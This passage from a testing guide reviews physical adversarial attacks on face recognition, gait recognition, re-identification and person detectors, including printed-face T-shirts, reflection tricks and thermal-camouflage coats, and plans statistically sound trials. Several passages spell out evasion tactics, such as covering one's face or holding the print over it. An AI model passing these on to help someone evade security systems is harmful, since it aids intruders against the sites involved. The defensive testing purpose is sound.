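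*Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector* (2025) reports that similarity scores fell by 14% on average between the digital and the physical attack. How much this loss matters depends on the match threshold. If the threshold is 0.64, an impostor who scored 0.70 in the digital attack would score about 0.60 in the physical one and no longer match.

A 3D surface changes the shape of the face as well as its colours. The best-known design, AT3D, is computer-generated and 3D-printed, and has to fit the wearer's face precisely. It transfers better to unknown recognisers than flat patterns do.

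Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, use a Victorian stage illusion. A sheet of glass between the camera and the attacker reflects a screen that shows the target, so the camera records the two faces on top of each other. They tested it on 100 identities, using photographs on a laptop in place of live attackers. The table gives the share of frames that four of their five recognisers matched to the target, or to a third person whose face was not in the picture. The percentages in the headings are the false match rates they used to set the threshold.

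| Recogniser | Target, at 5% | Target, at 1% | Third person, at 5% | Third person, at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 6.7% | 0% | 25.3% | 13.5% |
| VGG-Face | 6.1% | 2.8% | 20.4% | 0.4% |
| AdaFace | 8.4% | 5.5% | 0% | 0% |
| buffalo_l | 9.3% | 7.3% | 0% | 0% |

Fitzsimmons and Czajka report an IAPAR of up to 32.75%, for ArcFace at the looser threshold. Most of the matches behind this figure are to a third person. The ISO/IEC standard counts only cases where the system accepts the attacker as the target, which would give about 7%. At a false match rate of 5%, a door would also open for one stranger in 20 without any attack. The matches to the target on AdaFace and buffalo_l are better evidence, because most of them survive the stricter threshold.

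The evidence that the reflection also defeats PAD is weaker. Three PAD models passed 80% to 95% of frames with the reflection at full strength, but they also passed 90% to 95% of frames without it. Those frames showed photographs on a laptop screen, which working PAD should have flagged as attacks even without the reflection.

### A T-shirt with somebody else's face

All these designs except the reflection require computation. Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues simply printed a face on a T-shirt. An attacker could wear the shirt under a jacket, then open the jacket and hide his own face in front of an automated border gate. He needs a photograph of the target and, at a border, the target's passport, but he doesn't need access to the recogniser.

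The researchers made 100 shirts, each with a different computer-generated face. Eight people wore them in front of a white wall, and at least two people wore each shirt. Each wearer held eight poses, such as looking left, stretching the shirt, wearing a face mask and covering the face with the hands. The resulting T-shirt Face Presentation Attack database contains 1,608 attacks. In ISO/IEC 30107-3 terms, it has one species and 100 series, so the results don't depend on one unusually effective print.

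An attacker who wears a printed face needs the software to process that face and ignore his real one. Three public face detectors found the printed face in over 99% of cases on average, but they also found the wearer's real face in at least 96% of pictures in every pose but one. They found it 97% of the time even when the wearer had a face mask on. In the exception, wearers covered their faces with their hands, and the detectors found the real face in only 8% of pictures.

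The researchers then cut out the printed faces and compared them with reference pictures. Some references were the same picture that was on the shirt, as if the attacker had copied it from a stolen passport. Others were different pictures of the same computer-generated person. The table shows how often the printed faces matched the references.

| Recogniser | Reference picture | False match rate 0.1% | False match rate 1% |
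|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | Same as on the shirt | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| ArcFace | Different | 92.7% | 97.6% |
| Commercial system | Same as on the shirt | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Commercial system | Different | 96.7% | 99.1% |

In *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*, Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026) report an impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) of about 99% for an attacker who has the reference picture. The figure assumes that the software has already selected the printed face and that there is no presentation attack detection (PAD).

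A gate could refuse any picture with two faces in it. With RetinaFace, one of the three detectors, 88% of the pictures with covered faces would then get through, and none of the others. If 99% of those that got through matched, an attacker who covered his face would succeed about 87% of the time. An unattended gate would still be highly vulnerable, but an officer who saw a traveller hide his face behind his hands would have good reason to step in.

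The results for different reference pictures may also be higher than they would be for real people. A program made those pictures by changing the age, smile, lighting and angle of the same generated face, but a real passport photograph taken years earlier may differ more.

The commercial system was more vulnerable than ArcFace. A recogniser that handles folds and odd angles better is also better at matching faces printed on a shirt. By contrast, the stronger recognisers mostly resisted face paint. A buyer can hope that a newer recogniser will cope better with computed patterns, but not with copied faces.

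### Checking where the face is

Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues tested five PAD methods that had not been trained on T-shirt attacks and that examined only the face region. The best one combined a measure of how much depth varies across the face with a model of what genuine faces look like. Its equal error rate, the rate at which APCER and BPCER are equal, was 12.5%. When set to miss 5% of the T-shirt attacks, it flagged 18.5% of genuine faces. The two methods trained on other kinds of attack had equal error rates of 24% to 26%.

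A printed face may look natural in a cropped picture, but the full picture shows that it is on somebody's chest. Ibsen, Ide and colleagues propose detecting these attacks by running a face detector and a person detector on the whole picture, then measuring the vertical distance between the top edge of the lowest face box and the top edge of the highest person box. If the scaled distance exceeds a threshold, the system reports an attack.

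Suppose a picture is 720 pixels high and the box around the person starts 60 pixels from the top. A real face might start at 75 pixels, a difference of 15, while a face on the shirt might start at 380, a difference of 320. If the detector finds both faces, the check uses the one lower in the picture, so it still detects the shirt when the attacker hasn't hidden his own face.

The check correctly classified all 1,608 attacks and all 152 genuine presentations. The genuine presentations came from 19 people in the same eight poses. Zero errors among 19 people is consistent with up to about 15% of people causing false alarms. Treating the 152 pictures as independent would put the upper limit on the true BPCER at 2%, but pictures of one person are much alike.

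The earlier 12.5% comes from a different set of genuine pictures, 728 frontal faces, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. The improvement is still believable, because a cropped picture doesn't show where the face is on the body.

### When the position check can fail

Ibsen, Ide and colleagues assume that only one person is in view, which is realistic at a border gate that admits one traveller at a time. If a father stood next to his small daughter, the check would use his person box, which is the highest, and her face, which is the lowest, and report an attack. A street camera would often produce such false alarms. Matching each face to its own person box would help, but boxes overlap in a crowd. A single person could also cause a false alarm by raising their arms, if the person box then starts at their hands.

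The check also needs a working person detector. If the detector finds nobody, the check returns no score. A gate that treats a missing score as a pass would admit an impostor whose trousers or jacket hide him from the detector. Refusing entry without a score would prevent this, but an impostor might still get through by wearing clothing that shifts the person box to the lower part of the body. This shortens the distance between the top of the box and the printed face, so the attack may look like a genuine presentation. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

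All 1,608 attacks date from 2022 or earlier, before Ibsen, Ide and colleagues proposed the check, so none of the wearers was trying to evade it. An attacker who knows about the check could hold the printed face in front of his own, so that it appears where a real face normally would. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest adding a conventional PAD method that examines the cropped face. Against such an attacker, the system would depend on that second method, and the best one tested on these shirts had an equal error rate of 12.5%.

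## Clothing, bags and changed walking against gait and person re-identification

Gait recognition identifies people by their walk, and person re-identification relies mainly on their clothes and build. Both work from further away than face recognition and don't need a clear view of the face. Ordinary coats and bags already cause many errors in both, so a tester has to measure those errors before attributing any effect to an attack.

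### What the models measure

Most gait models use silhouettes. Segmentation software cuts the person out of each frame and keeps only the outline, which removes colour, texture and background. *MHRGait* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a model detects movement only through changes in the outline, which clothes, carried objects and segmentation errors also change. For example, a long coat hides the thighs, and a rucksack adds a hump.

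Other gait models estimate the positions of the joints or fit a 3D model of the body. Duan and colleagues leave out body shape and describe each frame by 184 numbers for the pose of the body and hands. These methods should depend less on clothes, but they still have to estimate where the knees are under a coat.

Re-identification models usually compare single pictures. A bright coat can make a person easier to find while he is wearing it. The table lists the effects expected from how the models work.

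| Change | Gait from silhouettes | Gait from joints or 3D pose | Re-identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose coat in every view | Hides the legs and adds bulk | Makes the joints harder to locate | Little harm, and may help |
| Coat taken off between cameras | Changes the outline | Smaller change | Removes a main cue |
| Bag | Adds to the outline and may restrict the arms | May restrict the arms | Helps if it is in both views |
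| Limp or shuffle | Changes the movement but not the height or build | Changes most of what the model measures | Little effect |
| Printed pattern | None, unless it disrupts segmentation | None, unless it disrupts the pose estimate | Can shift the embedding |

### Errors from ordinary coats and bags

CASIA-B, a standard indoor test set, shows 124 people from 11 angles, walking normally, carrying a bag and wearing a coat. Researchers usually report *rank-1 accuracy*, the share of searches in which the top candidate is the right person. *Temporal Sparse Adversarial Attack on Sequence-based Gait Recognition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports figures for one model, SelfGait: 91% for normal walking, 85% with a bag and 74% in a coat. An ordinary coat lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points. SelfGait is several years old, and the drop is probably smaller for newer models.

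CCPG, a newer dataset, has 200 people who change all their clothes, only the top or bottom half, or only their bag. *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) lists very low scores on it for two models based on joints, a type that ought to do well. When people changed all their clothes, GaitGraph2 (2022) was right 5% of the time and Gait-TR (2023) 16%. Guessing among the 100 people in the test would give 1%. The scores were hardly better when only the bag changed, at 6% and 18%, so clothing can't be the main problem. The estimated joint positions probably don't carry enough information to tell people apart. Duan and colleagues report that their pose-based model beats the earlier joint and 3D models they compared it with on CCPG, and that adding its pose data to silhouette models improves those too.

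Larger sets come from real surveillance cameras. Gait3D has 4,000 people filmed by 39 cameras in a supermarket, and GREW has about 26,000 people filmed in uncontrolled surroundings. *BarbieGait* (2026) reports rank-1 accuracy of 76.5% on Gait3D and 80.2% on GREW, but notes that clothing varies little in either set. According to *GaitSnippet* (2025), all the GREW recordings come from a single day. The 80.2% therefore mostly measures recognition of people in the clothes they wore earlier that day, and is weak evidence of how well the same method would recognize someone who returns a week later in a different coat.

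Rank-1 accuracy also measures an easier task than a watchlist search, because everyone in the test is in the database and a correct top match counts as a success however low its score. A watchlist system could therefore miss more people than these figures suggest.

In *RobustGait*, Sayera, Kumar and colleagues (2025) ran six gait models on silhouettes from four segmentation programs and found that accuracy depended strongly on which program they used. A supplier's accuracy figure therefore applies only to the combination of gait model and segmentation software that was tested. The researchers also degraded the videos in 15 ways. Blur, image noise and objects blocking the view reduced accuracy most, while fog, rain and snow reduced it less.

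An attacker might also be able to exploit this dependence. A print that made the software leave out an arm would change the silhouette, even though the gait model never receives the print as input. None of the gait attacks described below works this way.

### Wearing the target's clothes

The main physical study of gait spoofing by video, *Improving Gait Biometrics under Spoofing Attacks*, dates from 2013. Hadid, Ghahramani and colleagues used recordings of 22 people walking through an indoor tunnel in their normal clothes and again in identical white overalls. They then compared the walkers with each other as if each were trying to impersonate another.

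When everyone wore overalls, the equal error rate, at which false accepts and false rejects are equally frequent, rose from 4% to 28%. With the threshold set to reject 10% of genuine users, the system accepted about 60% of impostors in overalls. This rose to about 80% when each impostor targeted the person closest to him in build. Choosing a similar target without matching the clothes had less effect.

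These figures show that the system relied heavily on outline, but not that copying somebody's outfit works. Nobody dressed as a particular target, because the targets wore overalls too. Loose overalls also hide differences in body shape, so some of the errors may come from lost information rather than imitation. The 4% baseline is for a different group of 113 people in normal clothes, which makes the comparison less exact.

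The test is closer to a workplace with uniforms, such as a hospital. An impostor there needs no disguise beyond the staff uniform, and honest colleagues could trigger the same false matches. A buyer for such a site should ask for ordinary error rates measured with everybody in uniform.

Hadid and colleagues compared ten horizontal bands of the body separately, which reduced the false accepts from 60% to 15%, and from 80% to 20% for similar builds. Recognition without attacks became slightly worse. *Gait biometrics under spoofing attacks* (2015), a journal article by much the same team, tests two recognition methods on recordings from the same database, so it adds evidence about methods but not about more people.

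### Imitating or disguising a walk

None of the 22 people tried to walk like anybody else. The evidence on imitation comes mainly from motion sensors attached to the body. *Robust Analytics for Video-Based Gait Biometrics* (2021) describes a 2010 study of 50 people in which everyone reached a limit to how well they could copy another person's walk. The 2010 study probably used sensors too, because Hadid and colleagues knew of no video-based work on imitation before their own, which began in 2012.

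*Treadmill Assisted Gait Spoofing (TAGS)* (2020), which also concerns worn sensors, found that an imitator had more success against people of similar height and weight. It cites earlier work in which an imitator learned some walks in fewer than ten rounds of training but couldn't learn others in forty. Body size would probably matter at least as much on camera, because a silhouette shows it directly.

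Someone trying to avoid recognition only has to walk differently from usual. The presentation attack standard lists abnormal gait as an attack type, but none of these studies measures how often a deliberate limp or shuffle defeats a camera system. Hadid and colleagues mention earlier findings that a trench coat or flip-flops can significantly reduce recognition. If flip-flops can do this, a deliberate change in gait may well work too, at least for someone who can keep it up for the whole encounter.

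### Printed patterns against re-identification

A bold print would normally help a re-identification system, because it appears in both of the pictures being compared. An attacker therefore needs a pattern that makes the same person look different from one camera to the next. In *advPattern*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) compute one by minimising

average of S(a, c) − β × S(a, b), plus κ × V(p)

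Here a and b are pictures of the wearer from one camera, c is a picture from another camera, and pattern p is on the clothes in all three. S is the similarity score, V penalises fine noise, and β and κ are weights. The program pushes embeddings from different cameras apart and keeps those from the same camera together. Wang, Zheng and colleagues assume the attacker has full access to the model and suggest that he could collect the pictures by hiding cameras beside the real ones.

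Five people wore the printed patterns on campus streets and posed for still pictures at 14 positions, roughly 4 to 10 m from the camera. The paper reports that rank-1 accuracy fell from 87.9% to 27.1%, but the 87.9% is the model's accuracy on all 30 people in the dataset. The results for the individual positions imply that the model identified the five wearers every time without the pattern and about 26% of the time with it, a larger drop than the paper reports.

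It is also less certain. Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran 100 searches at each position, but every rank-1 result is a multiple of 20%, which suggests that each of the five wearers counted only once. The model still found four wearers at one position and none at four others. Five people are too few to show whether the position or the wearer caused these differences.

The wearers' average similarity to their own pictures fell only from about 0.84 to 0.69. They no longer ranked first because someone else in the database scored higher, which is more likely in a larger database. In the impersonation test, on a second model, 47% of searches identified the wearer as the chosen target.

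Su, Li and Gong (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Patches for Physical Attacks on Cross-Modal Pedestrian Re-Identification*, attack systems that match daytime pictures of people with infrared pictures taken at night. These systems can't compare colours, so the attack targets the edges and contours that appear in both kinds of picture. A generator uses a person's edges to create a pattern that disrupts those edges, and it doesn't need access to the re-identification model.

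Three people wore camouflage-style clothes made this way. When the system searched for them among 20 people, its rank-1 accuracy fell from 70–85% to zero. The right person was among the first five candidates in only 5–15% of searches. Random ordering would put them there about 25% of the time, so the clothes seem to have made the system rank the wearers below strangers instead of just hiding information. However, Su and colleagues describe no trial with ordinary camouflage, which also breaks up a person's contours.

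Neither study compares its pattern with a change of clothes. Wang, Zheng and colleagues dismiss this option because it would attract staff attention, but people often take off their coats in shops and stations. If removing a jacket defeats the system just as often as the computed pattern, the pattern adds little to the risk.

### Attacks on silhouettes that nobody wore

The most successful attacks on gait models change the data after capture. An attack by He and colleagues generates false silhouettes and inserts them into a recorded sequence. Adding four false silhouettes to a sequence of 30 lowered SelfGait's accuracy for normal walking from 91% to about 19%. With GaitSet, another model, replacing one frame in ten made the system identify the walker as a chosen person 66% of the time. Silhouettes of other real people had only a slight effect, so the generated shapes caused the errors.

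The same kind of attack lowered GaitGAN's accuracy only from 52% to 49%. GaitGAN averages all the silhouettes into one picture before comparing them, and a few odd frames have little influence on an average. A tester should therefore find out how a product combines its frames.

*An Experimental Consideration on Gait Spoofing* (Hirose, Nakamura and colleagues, 2023) generates a whole walking sequence from a single photograph of the target. A system built to recognise 34 people identified the fake as the target in up to 78% of cases. The photographs were frames from the same recordings the researchers used to build the system, so a picture from social media would probably work less well. *GaitProtector* (2026) also alters silhouettes, but to protect privacy when researchers share gait data.

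None of these three projects tested anything a person wore. Their results are relevant to faked video evidence, or to an attacker who can get into the software behind the camera, a case the presentation attack standard excludes. They don't show that a garment could have the same effect, since a person can't change shape for only one frame in ten.

The physical evidence on camera systems comes from 22 people in overalls, five in printed patterns and three in camouflage-style clothes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Gait Recognition* (2022) calls presentation attacks on gait "relatively unexplored", which still seems right. The evidence doesn't justify a supplier's claim that gait recognition is hard to fool or a seller's claim that adversarial clothing works against it.

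### What a gait test must add

A gait test needs full walking sequences, because still pictures don't show rhythm or stride. Volunteers should walk through the whole camera view from several directions, with enough room to settle into their normal pace. The tester should keep both the original video and the silhouettes. If recognition fails, the tester can check the silhouettes to see whether the segmentation software lost part of the body or the gait model failed on a good outline.

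Volunteers should also come back on different days. If the tester enrols and tests them within the same hour, they will have the same shoes, clothes and level of tiredness, and the system will look better than it is. A later session without any attack shows how often the system misses people under normal conditions.

Ordinary loose clothing is the most important control. In an invented example, a system recognises volunteers in 90% of walks in their usual clothes, 68% in a plain loose coat and 62% in a coat of the same cut with an adversarial pattern. The patterned coat lowers recognition by 28 percentage points, but the plain coat alone lowers it by 22. Tests of adversarial bags likewise need a plain bag of equal size and weight. For re-identification, the tester should add walks in which volunteers take off or swap an ordinary jacket between cameras.

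To test abnormal gait, the tester can ask volunteers to walk normally and then to try to avoid being recognised, first without practice and later with it. The tester should report the instructions and the amount of practice, because "abnormal" could mean anything from a slight shuffle to a crouch that any guard would notice. The genuine presentations should include people with a limp, a stick or a sore knee, because a system that flags unusual walking would wrongly stop them every day.

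## Planning and running a physical trial

A trial with three or five wearers can show that an attack works. ISO/IEC notes that a very large number of presentations isn't needed to establish whether an attack succeeds reproducibly. Showing that a system resists an attack takes many more presentations, because a short run without failures may be luck. The tester should therefore decide what the trial has to prove before making any garments. The tester then chooses the attacks, screens them on a computer, makes the objects, runs the trial, and puts extra effort into the attacks that succeed.

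### Writing the claim

Nobody can test the claim that a camera "resists adversarial clothing", because no result would clearly contradict it. Suppose a warehouse owner wants to buy an alarm system that detects intruders in a yard. A testable claim would be:

*When one adult walks across the north yard by day or under floodlights, wearing any printed shirt and trousers that an attacker could design using public models, the alarm system (software 4.2, confidence threshold 0.50) fails to raise an alarm in at most 5% of crossings.*

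| Part of the claim | In the example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Item | The alarm system, with its version and threshold | The supplier tests a more sensitive setting than the one it sells |
| Setting | One adult crossing the north yard, by day or under floodlights | Results from a bright corridor count as support |
| Attacker | Uses public models, without access to the product | The two sides argue afterwards about whether a pattern was fair |
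| Permitted objects | Printed shirts and trousers | The supplier dismisses a failure as out of scope |
| Error | No alarm during the whole crossing | Missed frames get confused with missed people |
| Maximum rate | 5% of crossings | Nobody can say how large the trial should be |

The word "any" means the 5% limit applies to the most effective garment. A good result supports the claim only for the species tested, and extending it to others requires judgement.

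The buyer and the supplier should agree on the sentence and the rule for passing before the trial, so that neither can change the definition of success after seeing the results.

### Choosing the attacks

The attack has to suit the sensor being tested. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) fixed insulating patches inside a coat to hide the wearer from thermal cameras, and used a program to choose the patches' positions (*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*). The coat looks ordinary to people nearby, so operators of sites with thermal cameras can't rely on guards to notice it.

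The model used to compute the pattern matters as much. When Zhu and colleagues computed the coat's layout on the detector YOLOv9, that detector missed about 80% of wearers indoors. The same coat hid its wearer from YOLOv8 only 50% of the time, and from DINO, a transformer detector, 19% of the time. A layout computed on several detectors together hid the wearer 57% to 68% of the time from six others, including YOLOv8 and DINO.

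A tester without access to the product should include adversarial patterns computed on several models. If the claim being tested covers attackers who have access to the product, the tester should compute patterns on the product itself.

The selection should also cover different kinds of design and different levels of effort, starting with clothes that anyone can buy. If camouflage from a shop defeats the alarm in 10% of crossings, the claim has already failed, and testing computed patterns can only make the result worse.

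### What simulation can replace

Making and testing fifty outfits would be expensive, but a computer can paste fifty patterns onto a simulated person overnight. Simulation can also keep the pose and lighting the same for every pattern. This is hard to do outdoors, where two people photographed a few minutes apart will differ slightly in posture and sunlight, and these differences can affect a detector too.

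*PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compared 23 physical attacks on 48 detectors in CARLA, a driving simulator. It tested each main attack on 7,200 images, covering every combination of three people or vehicles, ten weather conditions, two camera heights, eight directions, five distances and three places. The weather, light and camera positions were the same for every attack, and the controls were unaltered objects and objects with random noise.

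Most of the attacks on person detection had success rates below 20%, lower than their designers had reported. The most effective was the repeating texture from 2022. Lian and colleagues attribute the lower rates to newer detectors and more demanding test conditions. They also used existing patterns instead of computing new ones for each detector, so the results are weak evidence that the detectors would withstand a pattern made for them.

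Their success rate is the relative fall in recall (the share of people the detector finds), not the share of people missed. If a detector finds 80% of people in ordinary clothes and 60% of people wearing a pattern, the success rate is 25% (1 − 60/80), although the detector misses 40% of the wearers. A tester has to convert such a figure before comparing it with a physical trial.

#### A camouflaged car outdoors

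Adversarial camouflage can be much less effective on a real object than in simulation. In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) covered a Peugeot 307 in a computed pattern and photographed it from all sides. They compared the results with earlier ones from a simulation and a scale model. The table shows the share of images in which each detector missed the car, without and with the camouflage.

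| Detector | Simulation | Scale model | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.8% → 59.5% | 31.6% → 19.8% | 3.9% → 17.0% |
| YOLOv8 | 29.2% → 63.2% | 39.7% → 47.3% | 4.7% → 10.5% |
| RT-DETR | 13.1% → 63.3% | 32.8% → 62.8% | 0% → 2.5% |

The camouflage raised YOLOv5's miss rate by about 31 percentage points in simulation and 13 on the real car. YOLOv5 missed the scale model less often with the camouflage than without it, so its results don't fit Di and colleagues' description of an effect that weakens progressively from simulation to scale model to real car.

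The simulation also ranked the detectors in the wrong order. RT-DETR was the most affected of the three in simulation, with an increase of 50 points, but the least affected on the real car. A buyer who relied on the simulation would have rejected the detector that did best outdoors.

However, several things changed at once. The team had computed the pattern for a different car, so they stretched and enlarged it to fit the Peugeot. Making and fitting the film took about a week, and the light and camera positions differed between the two sets of photographs. Two other detectors, Faster R-CNN and SSD, missed the camouflaged car less often than the plain one, by 3.2 and 1.4 points. If changes in conditions can produce differences of that size, they may also account for the 2.5 points on RT-DETR. The 13 points on YOLOv5 are harder to attribute to conditions, but without a car in a random print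 for comparison, nobody can tell whether the computed design or just the bright colours caused them.

The study is good evidence that a success rate measured digitally may drop outdoors. It doesn't separate the effect of printing and daylight from the effect of moving the design to another car.

#### Ranking attacks

Simulation is better at ranking attacks on one detector, but not good enough to identify the most effective one. *AdvReal* tests the same patterns in simulation and on real clothes, so the results can be compared. The table shows success rates on YOLOv5. T-SEA is a pattern from 2023.

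| Pattern | Simulation, 1 to 4 m | Real clothes, 4 m, good light | Real clothes, 4 m, poor light |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvReal | 74% | 97% | 34% |
| Repeating texture of 2022 | 69% | 21% | 23% |
| Carried patch of 2019 | 52% | 27% | 11% |
| T-SEA | 51% | 81% | 98% |
| T-shirt pattern of 2020 | 44% | 8% | 14% |
| Natural-looking patch of 2021 | 16% | 0% | 0% |

The simulation correctly ranked the natural-looking patch last. But a tester who made only its three top-ranked patterns would have left out T-SEA, which was by far the most effective in poor light.

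Low success rates in simulation can also be misleading. The natural-looking patch succeeded in 16% of simulated images and in 65% of photographs of real clothes at 2 m. The physical tests didn't include plain clothes, so some of those misses may have had nothing to do with the pattern. Even so, the 16% would have been a poor basis for clearing the detector without a physical trial.

The simulated and physical results agree most closely for the thermal coats. YOLOv9 missed 5% of simulated people in ordinary clothes, 38% of those wearing randomly placed patches and 86% of those wearing patches in the computed layout. For real people indoors, the figures were 7%, 27% and 80%. Much of the agreement is probably because Zhu and colleagues built the simulated coat from thermal photographs of real clothes, taken by day and night, indoors and outdoors.

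A tester can use simulation to rank attacks if the simulation runs the same detector at the same settings, covers the distances and lighting of the real site, and agrees with a few physical measurements. The order of attacks with similar scores means little, so it is safer to drop only the clear failures and make several of the rest for the physical trial. Simulation can't show that a system is resistant, however low the success rates, because it covers only the patterns and conditions its designers included, and physical success rates may be several times higher.

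### Making the objects and their controls

The tester should make at least two copies of each garment, because print runs vary and a result from a single shirt may depend on an unusually good or faulty print. Before the trial, the tester should photograph every copy with the camera under test and compare the photographs with the design, because a print that is too dark makes the system look more robust than it is.

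Each garment also needs three controls in the same cut and size:

| Control | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Plain clothing | How often the system misses people anyway |
| A random print in similar colours | The effect of colour, contrast and material without the computed design |
| Ordinary camouflage | What an attacker could achieve with clothes from a shop |

The trial of the thermal coats shows how controls separate these effects. The same volunteers wore all three kinds of clothing at the same positions. The computed coat raised the indoor miss rate by 73 points. Insulating patches in any arrangement account for about 19 of those points, and the computed arrangement accounts for the other 54. Without the random coat, Zhu and colleagues would have had to attribute the whole increase to the design.

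The warehouse claim depends only on the total miss rate. If the alarm misses 7% of people in plain clothes, the system already exceeds the 5% limit without anyone wearing a patterned shirt. The controls help decide what to do next, because a better camera may reduce ordinary misses without reducing those caused by the computed pattern.

Each combination of distance, angle and light needs its own control. In the digital tests by Wang and colleagues, the detector missed 14% of people in random camouflage at 45° but 49% at 90°, probably because a person seen from the side gives it fewer cues. At 90°, it missed 46% of people wearing the repeating texture from 2022, slightly fewer than in random camouflage, although the camouflage covered more of the clothing. Without that control, the 46% could be mistaken for a successful attack.

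Controls can also expose a bad definition of success. In the digital tests in *AdvReal*, a plain white print counted as a successful attack on YOLOv2 in 71% of images when the minimum overlap between boxes (IoU) was 0.9, but in less than 1% when it was 0.5. In most of the images counted as successes at 0.9, YOLOv2 had still detected the person, but with a less accurate box.

### An example matrix

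A matrix lists the conditions in which each garment has to be tested. The one below covers the warehouse claim.

| Factor | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Wearers | Adults of different heights and builds | 15 |
| Route, which sets distance and angle | Towards the camera from 12 m to 3 m; away from it; across the view at 4 m; across at 10 m; diagonally with a turn | 5 |
| Light | Daylight; floodlights | 2 |
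| Movement | Normal walk; brisk walk | 2 |

Each wearer makes 20 crossings (5 × 2 × 2) in each garment, so 15 wearers make 300. One patterned outfit and its three controls need 1,200 crossings, which take 40 hours at two minutes each. Each additional garment adds 300 crossings. The best reason to screen patterns beforehand is the time a physical trial takes.

The trial should include distances beyond the range for which the designer computed the pattern. The thermal coats worked in at least 78% of images when the wearer faced the camera from 3 to 8 m away, but they quickly lost their effect beyond 8 m. A tester who measured only at 10 m would have concluded that the attack hardly worked, although an intruder has to pass the camera at some point.

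Zhu and colleagues found that crossing the arms lowered the attack's success by 20 to 21 points, because the arms covered the front of the coat. Lifting or spreading the arms lowered it by only 2 to 8 points. An attacker would soon learn to keep his arms down, so testers should ask volunteers to do the same and test other postures as extra conditions.

Filming several volunteers together saves time. In their trial of visible-thermal clothing, Zhu and colleagues filmed groups of two to four people in different outfits, which also gave everyone the same light. This works when the trial counts detection boxes in images. In a trial of an alarm, wearers have to cross one at a time, because a person in plain clothes would set it off for the whole group.

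### How many wearers and crossings

Suppose the alarm misses 5% of crossings. The chance of no misses in n independent crossings is then 0.95ⁿ. For 59 crossings this is 4.8%, so a run of 59 without a miss would be unlikely if the true miss rate were 5% or higher. Zero misses in 59 trials therefore bounds the rate below 5% with 95% confidence. To bound it below 1%, testers need 299 trials without a miss, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%.

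One miss raises the number of trials needed for the 5% bound from 59 to 93. The tester has to choose between these two plans in advance. If he starts with 59 trials and adds 34 only when he sees one miss, a system with a true miss rate of 5% has two chances to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 4.8% to about 7.5%.

All these numbers assume that the crossings are independent, but 20 crossings by one person aren't. A tall man in a shirt that fits him badly may set off the alarm every time, while a shorter colleague gets through again and again. Statisticians describe this with an *intraclass correlation*, which is 0 if crossings by one person are no more alike than crossings by different people, and 1 if they always have the same outcome. The effective sample size is approximately

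number of crossings ÷ (1 + (crossings per wearer − 1) × correlation)

With 20 crossings per wearer and a correlation of 0.3, 300 crossings are equivalent to 300 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 45, independent trials. Zero misses in 45 independent trials puts an upper bound of about 6.4% on the miss rate. The example matrix is therefore too small to support the warehouse claim, even if the alarm never misses.

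| Design | Crossings | Effective sample | Upper bound after zero misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 wearers, 20 crossings each | 300 | 45 | 6.4% |
| 15 wearers, 40 crossings each | 600 | 47 | 6.1% |
| 30 wearers, 10 crossings each | 300 | 81 | 3.6% |

Doubling the number of wearers helps much more than doubling the crossings per wearer, and it solves the problem without any extra crossings. The owner should recruit 30 people and have each of them walk all five routes in both kinds of light, half of them at a normal pace and half briskly. This design also gives a bound of about 4.3% for daylight and floodlights separately, so good results by day can't hide a weakness at night. The trial is still too small to support separate claims about each route.

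The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption. It can't be estimated from a trial without misses, so the tester has to estimate it from a pilot, an earlier trial or the control garments, and should show how the bound changes with a higher value. In the worst case, a correlation of 1, each wearer counts as a single observation, and 15 wearers without a miss give an upper bound of about 18% on the miss rate.

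Zhu and colleagues took 6,000 images from 100 videos of eight volunteers, which is probably about 1,000 indoor images for each kind of clothing. If those 1,000 were independent, the 80% success rate would be accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points. Assuming a correlation of 0.3 between images of the same person, the same calculation gives an effective sample of about 26 and a margin of about 15 points. The computed coat is still clearly more effective than the random one, but small differences between conditions, such as 78% in sunshine and 75% in fog, could easily be chance.

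Measuring an error rate takes more data than bounding one. For genuine presentations, ISO/IEC recommends exceeding the "rule of 30", which requires at least 30 errors to estimate a rate to within about 30% of its true value with 90% confidence. If the alarm misses 3% of people in plain clothes, recording 30 misses will take about 1,000 crossings, so the 300 plain crossings in the example will give only a rough baseline.

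### Running the trial

The tester should freeze the software and its settings before the first crossing. The supplier's staff may watch but shouldn't adjust anything. In its guidance on security evaluations, ISO/IEC considers it essential that the developer doesn't know in advance who the test crew will be, since a supplier could otherwise tune the system to those people.

Lines on the ground can mark where a crossing starts and ends. For each crossing, the tester records the wearer, garment code, route, time, light and temperature, and whether the alarm went off. Temperature matters because on days above about 30 °C, the insulating patches in the thermal coats came close to body temperature and the pattern became harder to see. A crossing in ordinary clothes at the start and end of each session checks that the alarm is working.

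Each wearer should put on the garments in random order, because results can change over the course of a trial. The success rate of the thermal coats, for instance, fell from 83% to 78% over five hours. If everyone wore the patterned outfit in the morning and the controls in the afternoon, changes in the clothes, the light and the wearers' energy would all look like effects of the pattern. The test report should give the order, and ISO/IEC also requires it to state whether presenters or test subjects took part more than once.

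Some crossings will go wrong, for example when a delivery van blocks the view. The tester needs a written rule for when to repeat a crossing, and has to apply it before checking whether the alarm went off. The tester should keep the complete original video. If the alarm misses someone, the recording may show whether the detector failed, the tracker lost the person or the alarm software ignored a good detection.

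### From frames to encounters

The warehouse owner needs to know how many intruders get through, and the share of frames in which an attack succeeds is a poor measure of this. If a garment hides its wearer in 90% of frames and a crossing lasts 30 independent frames, the detector has a 96% chance of detecting the wearer at least once (1 − 0.9³⁰).

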